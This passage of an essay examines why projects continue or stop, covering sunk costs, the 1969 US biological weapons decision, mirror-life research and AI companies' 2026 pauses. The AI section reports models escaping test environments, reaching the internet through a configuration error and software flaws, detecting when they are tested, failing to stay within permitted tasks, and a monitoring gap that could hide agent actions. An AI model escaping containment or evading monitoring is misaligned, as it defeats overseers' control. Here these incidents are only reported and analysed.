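In the original worked example, the benefit was 130 and the expected harm 10. Suppose overruns have already raised spending to 120, with 20 still to pay. Finishing is worth 130 − 20 − 10 = 100, but someone who compares the final cost of 140 with the benefit of 130 will stop anyway.

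A mental budget therefore works against the sunk-cost effect and can stop a runaway project. But it responds only to spending, so a weapons programme that stays within its budget gets no signal to stop when the threat disappears or the danger grows. If a project does go over budget, safety work or cleanup may be cut first, because neither brings in a return. Heath expects people to escalate mainly when they have set no budget or can't easily track what they spend, and few laboratories record how many evenings their researchers work.

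In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing product affected managers' later commitment differently from dropping a promising one. A warning against escalation may therefore be the wrong advice for a manager who has just given up too early.

Explicit estimates of future returns also reduce the influence of past spending. This is the simplest remedy, since it only gives people the forward-looking comparison. Its weakness is that the project's own staff usually make the estimates.

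### Changing who decides

Kelly and Milkman advise handing the decision to a newcomer to counter self-justification. Field data on banks fit this advice, because escalation fell when top managers left. Sharing the first decision may also help. In an experiment quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, people who had started a failing project as part of a group escalated less often and less severely than people who had decided alone.

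However, *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, in *Psychological Science*, warns that oversight and divided responsibility take substantial resources and have adverse effects. In 2002, Gerry McNamara and colleagues documented one of these effects at a bank that used closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker on loans. Both steps appeared to reduce escalation, but they applied only after a loan officer had reported that a borrower had become riskier, so an officer could avoid them by not reporting it.

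Many loan officers seem to have rated borrowers too favourably to avoid closer monitoring or being replaced. They were more likely to keep doing so if an honest rating would have triggered either one, and the two threats had almost the same effect, with estimated coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50. The bank's commitment to these borrowers then grew by more than 30 per cent on average. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, which quotes the study at length, judges that the policy was still an improvement overall.

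Another large bank normally moved each loan officer to new borrowers after three years, whether or not anything had gone wrong. As the date approached, the officers' ratings became more accurate and included more bad news. A successor would soon have found the problems anyway, and being caught hiding them would have looked worse than reporting them. Replacing people on a fixed date therefore gives them a reason to disclose bad news that they would have reason to hide if it triggered their replacement. The same probably applies to outside reviews of a dangerous laboratory. If an accident report triggers the review, staff have a reason not to report accidents.

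Even an honest handover may change little if the successor agrees with the person who left. In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009, *Preference-based escalation*) found that people who had made the original choice reinvested more because they liked the chosen option more. People who had not made the choice but preferred the same option reinvested about as much. A deputy who has always believed in the project is therefore likely to run it much as the old director did. Appointing an opponent would remove that preference, but an opponent might also stop a project worth finishing.

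The evidence that changing who is responsible for a project reduces escalation is not strong either. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested this in a 2022 replication of Staw's experiment, and FORRT records the result as mixed. At Shoreham, a new chief executive kept seeking a licence for years.

### The American biological weapons programme

The United States began working on biological weapons during the Second World War and opened its main laboratory, Camp Detrick in Maryland, in 1943. By the late 1960s, the army had stocks of the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, among other agents. Trials over the Pacific had suggested that an aircraft could infect animals across a wide area. Although the programme was working by its own standards, Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely on 25 November 1969, limited research to defence and ordered plans for disposing of the stocks.

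Nixon had been president for ten months and hadn't approved any of the biological weapons programme. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked in spring 1969 for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, the first thorough one in more than a decade. The public was uneasy because thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah in 1968 after a trial of nerve gas. Critics attacked the chemical and biological programmes together, although nerve gas is a chemical weapon.

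The review found little military use for germ weapons. People take days to fall ill, so the weapons were no help in a battle, and a change of wind could carry the germs anywhere. The United States could already retaliate against a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government's arms control agency, also argued that a country with nuclear weapons had every reason not to show poorer countries how to make biological weapons, which were a cheap alternative.

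He argued that stopping had its own benefits, including a better chance of an international ban. Britain had already proposed a ban, and the United States could hardly support it while making the weapons.

Few people stood to lose much from the end of the American biological weapons programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the option, but no branch of the services was built around these weapons. The researchers at Detrick had the most to lose. The government continued defensive research there, turned part of the site into a cancer research centre, and converted a production plant in Arkansas into a toxicology laboratory. As with Arkes's tent project, a new use for the work may have made the programme easier to give up.

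The same review covered chemical weapons. Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the stockpile, and his promise did not cover the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. The president, the critics and the year were the same for both programmes, so they can't explain why only the biological one ended. The armed forces valued chemical weapons more and had more people and factories committed to them. The United States did not finish destroying the chemical stockpile until 2023.

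It was also unclear whether the 1969 decision covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make, so Nixon had to extend it to them in February 1970. Even then, somebody at the Central Intelligence Agency kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which came to light during a Senate investigation in 1975. The toxin cost little to keep and was easy to hide, which may be why it survived an order that closed whole buildings.

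The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons internationally, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a much larger programme than the American one had been. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons didn't depend on the Soviet Union doing the same, because he had concluded that the weapons added little even if the Soviet Union had them.

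### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Cells build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror cell would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Mirror bacteria grown in tanks might produce these drugs cheaply, and ordinary viruses could not infect them. Making such a bacterium is also among biology's clearest examples of a technically sweet problem.

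In 2019, the US National Science Foundation funded Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and several colleagues to start work towards a mirror cell. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Several of them had worked on mirror molecules or on building cells. The group argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong evidence emerged that they would not be dangerous.

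They reasoned that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed in people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. Much of this argument comes from immunology and ecology, which chemists absorbed in making a mirror enzyme would have had little reason to study.

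According to the warning, a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would require large investments. In 2016, a Chinese group led by Ting Zhu made a small mirror enzyme that could copy short stretches of mirror DNA, and in 2022 the group reported a much larger one that makes mirror RNA. A mirror cell would also need a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, which consists of more than 50 proteins and three long strands of RNA. No laboratory has yet built even an ordinary living cell from separate molecules.

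Adamala gave up the goal of making a mirror cell, which might have made her famous, but she kept the rest of her field. The warning against mirror cells did not extend to mirror drugs or ordinary synthetic cells, and no one had built a factory or hired a large staff to make mirror cells.

Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss where research on mirror life should stop. A mirror ribosome is the hardest case to decide, because it would help people make drugs but also bring a mirror cell closer. The bioethics committee that advises UNESCO recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Some synthetic biologists think the alarm is premature, since nobody knows whether such a cell would survive outside a laboratory. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* wrote in its annual Doomsday Clock statement that the international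 community still had no plan for the risk.

### Early stops and late stops

Researchers renounced their own goal of creating mirror life on the basis of an argument, before any accident. This seems encouraging, but almost none of the forces that keep projects going were strong in this case. Little money had gone into building a whole mirror cell, and the goal was at least ten years away, so there was hardly any completion effect. The work had not yet failed either, so nobody had a failure to justify.

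Even an unbiased group would find it easier to stop early. In the original worked example, a warning of an expected harm of 60 would end the project before it started, but not after the group had spent 80.

The biological weapons programme ended much later, after 26 years, but by 1969 the army already had the weapons. Nobody was waiting to see whether they would work, and no final step remained. Shoreham was also finished when its owners gave it up. None of these cases shows what stops a dangerous project that is 90 per cent complete, as Los Alamos roughly was in May 1945.

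| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Weapons already made | At least ten years from the goal |
| Who called for the stop | A new president, after a review | Scientists, some of whom had worked towards it |
| What they lost | Weapons with little military use | A distant goal |
| What continued | Defensive research, and chemical weapons | Mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells |
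| Known rivals | The Soviet Union, which carried on in secret | No laboratory close to success |

Choosing projects because they ended also creates a problem, since a feature they share may be just as common among projects that continued. Harry Truman was a new president when he inherited the atomic bomb project in April 1945, and he went ahead with it. Nixon himself inherited the war in Vietnam and kept American troops there for four more years. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons, so they had the same reason as Nixon to think biological weapons added little, but they expanded their biological weapons programme.

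A scientist who dropped a dangerous idea after a week probably left no record, so the known cases may make stopping look rarer than it is. A fairer test would list hazardous projects whose justification had weakened, chosen without knowing what happened next, and then compare those that ended with those that continued.

With only two selected cases, the most useful evidence is the contrast between biological and chemical weapons, because so much else was the same. It suggests that a new leader can end a programme that few powerful people need, but is less likely to end one that many of them need.

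### Arguing for a stop from the inside

On 1 July 1965, George Ball, the American undersecretary of state, sent President Johnson a memorandum against committing large numbers of combat troops to Vietnam. *Early termination of failing projects* (Meyer, 2012) quotes it as a warning about escalation. Ball argued that it would be easiest to stop before the losses began. He predicted that heavy casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process", because the country could not then stop without humiliation. He thought humiliation was more likely than success, even after terrible losses.

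Johnson sent more troops later that month. He did not punish Ball, who kept his post until he resigned in 1966. James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the White House, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that officials asked Ball from time to time to state his case. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right, and let the others feel that they had listened to both sides. On this account, a dissenter whom everyone expects to dissent may even make it easier for officials to continue.

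Groups can also discourage dissent before anybody voices it. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes the researchers Marco Janssen and Marten Scheffer, who argue that once a group has decided unanimously, the easiest way to stay unanimous is to stick to the decision, so members who see bad news don't suggest stopping.

Someone who suggests stopping a project may lose other people's trust. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, observers rated decision makers who escalated as more trustworthy than those who didn't, and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. The observers had some reason to trust them, because those who had escalated later returned 15 per cent more. Decision makers were just as likely to escalate in private, so they weren't doing it only to impress observers. The experiments didn't cover projects that endangered outsiders, who might well trust the person who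 stopped.

In June 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to withdraw Oppenheimer's access to secret information, a day before it would have expired anyway. The hearing board had called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, but the Commission's majority mainly cited his associations and what it called defects of character. His advice against the bomb was therefore not an official reason for the decision, but it had been among the charges, and other government scientists could see what had happened to him. When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, he faced a security file containing invented allegations.

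The critics of mirror life fared better. They published together, so no one stood out as disloyal, and most had secure university posts and other research to go back to. No employer or government was counting on a mirror cell from them. Meselson was similarly free to oppose biological weapons in 1969, since he had never made them and his job at Harvard did not depend on them. He also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, as a former Harvard colleague and sent him papers directly.

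## Why AI researchers and companies continue, pause or stop

The scientists who turned against mirror life had university posts and other research to go back to. Most people who build the largest AI systems work for companies competing to build them first, and some of these people believe the technology could kill everyone. In September 2026, one of them resigned publicly, and two senior colleagues agreed with him but stayed. Their employers have paused work on new models several times and then started again.

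### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student in 1972. When people asked how he could work on something that might be dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about going ahead with whatever is technically sweet. Metz (2023) reports in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that he had stopped saying this by the time he left Google that spring.

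The remark doesn't fit Hinton's career very well, because for most of it his solution didn't work. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, writes that most researchers thought neural networks mildly interesting at best and a waste of time at worst. Hinton told graduate students that the approach wasn't a lost cause, and thought it might succeed a century later, after his death. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the machine that destroys the world was a neural network, because the film made the technology look promising. An observer in 1990 could easily have seen his persistence as escalation of commitment, but he turned out to be right that the networks would work.

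By 2023, Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for about fifty years. If past effort had been keeping him committed, its influence should have been strongest then. But he changed his mind about the dangers of AI within about a year, after Google and OpenAI had trained systems on much larger amounts of text, and he told the New York Times reporter Cade Metz that part of him regretted his life's work. He was 75, however, and Google had bought his three-person company for $44 million a decade earlier. A 35-year-old researcher with the same doubts would have had more to lose by leaving.

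Hinton consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. This excuse is about what rivals would do, not about past effort. It is weaker for the decades when few others believed in his approach than for 2023, when several companies were pursuing it.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would progress. He later founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. Bengio could keep using what he knew, as the Detrick laboratories did when they turned to cancer research, and this may have made the change easier.

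Both men say they changed course because the technology improved faster than they had expected. Neither says that his original reasons for doing the work had ceased to apply. By the time they came to see the danger as greater, other people could already continue the work without them.

In an interview with Rogelberg (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Hinton said that short-term profits drive the owners of AI companies, while researchers work on whatever makes them curious. He said the researchers have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images, and don't start by asking what will happen to humanity. Feynman similarly said that at Los Alamos he stopped thinking about why he was there. Hinton's description doesn't fit everyone, since some researchers at these companies think mostly about what will happen to humanity.

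### Shares that have not yet vested

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he specialised in pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

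AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees own only after staying for a set period. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested.

A reward like this can be mistaken for a sunk cost because both make people reluctant to leave. Suppose a researcher has worked at a company for three years and will receive shares worth $500,000 in two months. She cannot get the three years back, but the shares are payment for staying two more months, so she should consider them, along with the harm she thinks the work may do, when deciding whether to stay. To tell whether she is staying for the shares or because of her past effort, she can imagine that the company gives her the shares today. If she would then resign, the shares were the reason, but if she would still feel that leaving wasted three years,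 it is the past effort.

A researcher's fascination with a problem and her sense of identity come partly from years of past work, which made her an expert and gave her friends who care about the problem. But if she left, she would lose the future enjoyment of that expertise and those friendships. That loss is real, and it would be a mistake to tell her that counting it is a sunk-cost fallacy.

Once an employee's shares have vested, she keeps them whether she stays or goes. They may still give her a reason not to criticise the company when she leaves, since their value depends on the company's. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI but criticised it just as sharply.

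Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. That would fit the idea that unvested shares delay departures, but people who stay for the money seldom say so. Coxon's case can't separate the effect of past effort from that of unvested shares either, because he had little past effort at Anthropic to abandon and gave up the shares anyway.

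He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners. The deciding factor was the combination of that pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor, including models that can detect when researchers are testing them.

### Those who stay

Two Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Nolan quotes him as saying that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that worry about the technology increases with seniority. He blamed commercial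 pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors for the companies' decision to continue.

Neither of them mentions money already spent. At Los Alamos, secrecy and a cover story kept Rotblat's colleagues from learning of his doubts about the project. At Anthropic, anyone who reads the news can learn what senior staff think, and the work continues, so ignorance of one another's doubts can't be the main explanation there.

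Marks is explaining why companies continue, not why he stays. Someone who works on safety may think that leaving would make a disaster more likely. For a researcher who makes models more capable, the usual argument is that one resignation changes nothing. That is true only if somebody equally able would take the job, or if another company would cause the same harm anyway. Suppose neither is the case, the company's work carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and 1,000 researchers contribute equally. If one resignation removed a thousandth of the risk, it would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of eight billion deaths, or 800,000 deaths on average.

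Both assumptions may be close to true, so a joint demand makes more sense than a lone resignation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan, the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and they called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They didn't promise to leave if nobody built such tools. Yeni Şafak quotes Coxon as also urging fellow researchers to "call for different conditions". He said that slowing the race might take formal agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some advances.

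### What companies have spent and what they have only planned

Press reports in 2026 put OpenAI's planned spending on computing power up to 2030 at $750 billion, and later at $856 billion. Planned spending is not a sunk cost, because the company can still decide not to spend the money, so these figures don't show that it is too late to stop. How much OpenAI could save by stopping depends on how much it has already paid and on the terms of its contracts. The example below uses invented amounts for a plan that totals 100.

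| Part of the plan | Amount | Saved by stopping now |
|---|---|---|
| Already paid for chips and buildings | 20 | 5, by selling them |
| Promised in contracts | 30 | 18, after cancellation fees of 12 |
| Announced, but with no contract | 50 | 50 |

In this case, stopping would save 73 of the 100. The real proportions for OpenAI might be quite different, and suppliers have a strong incentive to ask for large cancellation fees.

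Stopping a training run also needn't leave the hardware idle. The same kind of chips can run existing models for paying customers or carry out safety experiments, whereas the Shoreham reactor could only make electricity. In that respect, an AI company can pause more cheaply than the Long Island Lighting Company could. It is still under pressure to continue, because it must earn enough to meet its contract payments and may need a better model than its rivals' to do so. That pressure comes from future payments, even though the company committed to them in the past.

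An increase from 750 to 856 would be a sign of escalation only if something had gone wrong with the business, and revenue and investment show no sign of that. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest stock-market flotation in history. Staw's students had to decide what to do about a division that was losing money, a decision nobody at these companies faces. The bad news concerns safety, so the AI companies look more like Los Alamos in 1945, where the device worked and the open question was whether anybody should finish it.

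### The pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, these companies responded to bad news about safety by stopping for a while. If they were escalating their commitment, they should have pressed on.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops a pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate | Competitors might not pause |
| August | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | A model had escaped its closed testing environment |
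| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a more powerful model | |
| About 20 September | OpenAI pauses again | A research model had reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | It had tightened security |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed its next flagship model | It wanted stronger safeguards |

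Anthropic's change of policy in February is the strongest evidence for escalation. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, which is the kind of stopping rule that Simonson and Staw found most useful. It gave up the promise when pausing would have cost far more than in 2023. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Fear of rivals would explain that exception, whereas a company driven by past spending should be reluctant to pause however far ahead it was.

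OpenAI's August pause followed a July test in which its models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused and was shifting resources towards safety. Ten days later, OpenAI began training a model that it told reporters was significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model.

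The next pause was also short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the pause's length, so it began on about 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

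OpenAI's pause was more than a token gesture because the company had a definite question, answered it by experiment and acted on the answer, as any group that pauses to learn something should. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

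The pauses dealt with whether the models could escape. They weren't designed to settle whether OpenAI should train a more powerful model at all, and fixing a software flaw can't settle that. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its first pause. A company that trusts its latest security repair after several escapes may be making the same mistake that Shoreham's owners made with their cost estimates, even if each repair is a good one. But engineers make most things safer by finding and fixing flaws, and a few months of incidents is too little evidence to show whether the repairs are catching up with the models' ability to escape.

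OpenAI's shelved release is some evidence against the idea that people can't stop a project near its end. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The model was already built and its release was only weeks away, so the completion effect should have been near its strongest. But OpenAI gave up only a product, and could use what it had learned in the next model. Abandoning a release is much easier than abandoning a line of research, and only ending the research would be comparable to stopping work on the bomb.

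### After "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said almost immediately that he agreed. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare agreement on such a critical issue, while other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

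At first, Anthropic's actions didn't match Amodei's words. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), a group reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still speed up when nobody else is slowing down. But it does mean that the essay alone is poor evidence of a change.

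His second essay, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News reports that Amodei denied any safety incident had caused the delay and said the company wanted a higher standard of safety before training such a model. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said the delay would grow if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January.

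This tests escalation better than OpenAI's pauses do, because the company was not responding to a recent accident and stopped before the most expensive stage. It is some evidence against the view that these companies cannot stop themselves. However, six weeks is a short delay, and a decision to extend it would be more informative than the original decision.

The delay may also have suited the company. UA.News' Chinese-language article *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports an argument by Semafor's Reed Albergotti that slowing down is good for the laboratories themselves. Each more powerful model costs far more than the last, so investors can see a path to profit more easily if spending stops growing. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the essay, but that may have had little to do with the delay, since on the same day a broker began recommending the shares and the company joined a major stock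 index. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed that the industry should slow down, and a slowdown would reduce his company's sales. It matters who would lose from stopping, as it did in Nixon's choice between biological and chemical weapons.

Critics suspect another motive. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to win rules that would hamper its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, and that they have less power over issues the public is watching. The motive Sacks alleges concerns future profits rather than past spending.

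### The competition explanation

Marks, Coxon and Amodei all mention rivals when they explain why companies continue. Competition can make a company take risks even if it has spent nothing yet. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried to observe this directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

The researchers recruited 471 people online and could analyse data from 338 of them. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid slightly more in that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players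 split the prize.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was

> maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

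The next table gives a player's average earnings over an average race of nine rounds if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | You Unsafe, rival Safe | You Safe, rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player does better by matching the rival's choice, so the best choice depends on what the player expects the rival to do. Two players who trust each other to choose Safe can earn 59 each, but a player who chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival gets almost nothing.

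Participants chose Unsafe in 64.0 per cent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. The results supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions, which were that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices.

They then looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test, and the clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simplest model that included the previous round, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4. In a model that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairing two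 reckless people together.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimate was reversed, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. In a simpler analysis that averages over these situations, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, which is partly to be expected because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

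So the experiment better supports the idea that people copy a reckless rival than the idea that they become reckless when they fall behind. Its design also limits what it can show about AI companies. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI accident could hurt people who had no part in the race. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. Both choices moved the race forward and nobody could stop, so the experiment tested how carefully people continue but can't show why they continue at all.

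We would expect a company driven by competition to slow down once it could verify that its rivals had slowed, and a company escalating its commitment because of past investment or pride to find another argument for continuing. Nobody has tested this, partly because a joint slowdown might count as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful.

Fear of rivals can also persist after the facts no longer justify it, as fear of a German bomb did at Los Alamos. Coxon told Mills that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. An AI company that gives competition as its reason for continuing should find out how close its competitors are, as the Alsos mission did for Germany, and whether they would accept an agreement.

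### Whether the benefits justify continuing

A company may also continue because it thinks the finished technology will be worth the risk. Metz reports that industry leaders hope for breakthroughs in areas from drug research to education. Amodei writes in his second essay that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei's claim is also hard to reconcile with Hubinger's statement that there is no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

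Even if the optimists are right about the benefits, that supports building the technology at some point, and it may not support building it now. Take a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and suppose a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good. Then

> 0.9 × benefit − 0.1 × 9 × benefit = 0

and the project just breaks even. Suppose waiting a year would cost 2 per cent of the benefit. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points, from 10 per cent to 9.8. People who think a catastrophe would be far more than nine times as bad shouldn't go ahead at 10 per cent at all, and would accept a much longer wait to reduce the risk. All this assumes that nobody else builds the dangerous system in the meantime, so the case for waiting leads back to competition. The company would also bear only a small part of a catastrophe,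 which gives it a reason to weigh the harm too lightly.

Executives at both companies also argue that more capable models are safer because they follow users' intentions more often. Nolan reports that they concede the consequences can be more severe when such a model goes wrong. If a new model goes wrong half as often but does three times as much damage each time, expected harm rises by 50%.

Amodei's case for Anthropic also rests on influence. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to adopt them. For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become interested in the practice. thezvi grants that this works, but objects that a company can set an example from second place, so the strategy doesn't require Anthropic to race for the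 lead. If that is right, the need for influence is a reason to stay in business but a much weaker reason to train the next model as soon as possible.

### What a researcher or a laboratory could do

Researchers can ask whether they would start the project today. For half-finished work, a fairer question is whether they would continue if someone had given them the project in its present state for free. AI companies have a natural point at which to ask the first question, because each new model requires a new and very expensive round of pretraining. Before pretraining begins, most of the cost and nearly all of the danger are still to come. Anthropic's delay in November came at that point, while OpenAI's 11-day pause in September interrupted work already under way.

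Researchers and companies can write down their current reason for continuing and what would make them drop it. Rotblat did this in effect, and he noticed when his reason no longer applied. Feynman said he had failed to remember his. "Our rivals are less responsible" is too vague for anyone to tell when it has stopped being true. A laboratory could instead name the rivals it is worried about, estimate how far behind they are, and say what kind of agreement or law would be enough for it to slow down. It should then review that reason on a fixed date. Wilson's group at Los Alamos agreed to continue so that the founders of the United Nations would know about the bomb, and he doesn't describe anybody raising the question again after the founders signed the Charter in June 1945. An individual researcher could list unvested shares separately, because they may be a good reason to stay for two months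 but a poor reason to believe that the work is safe.

Somebody who did not begin the work should review those reasons. The experiments on changing the decision-maker give only modest support for this, and a reviewer who already loves the project will probably approve it. Amodei has proposed that the law should require embedded assessors, independent experts with the same access as employees, to check how well a company follows its safety rules. The pilot review by METR and Redwood suggests that outsiders can find what insiders have missed. But assessors who only check compliance will not be asked whether the next model should be built unless a laboratory explicitly adds that question to their review. The laboratory would also need people rather than a model to answer it, because o4-mini's investment decisions changed with the role it was playing.

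Companies should hold reviews on fixed dates as well as after accidents, so that staff gain less by hiding an incident. The best time is probably shortly before each pretraining run. Staff with doubts will find it easier to raise them together, as the signatories of the July letter did, than one at a time. A company that wanted to hear those doubts could also let people who resign over safety keep the shares that were about to vest.
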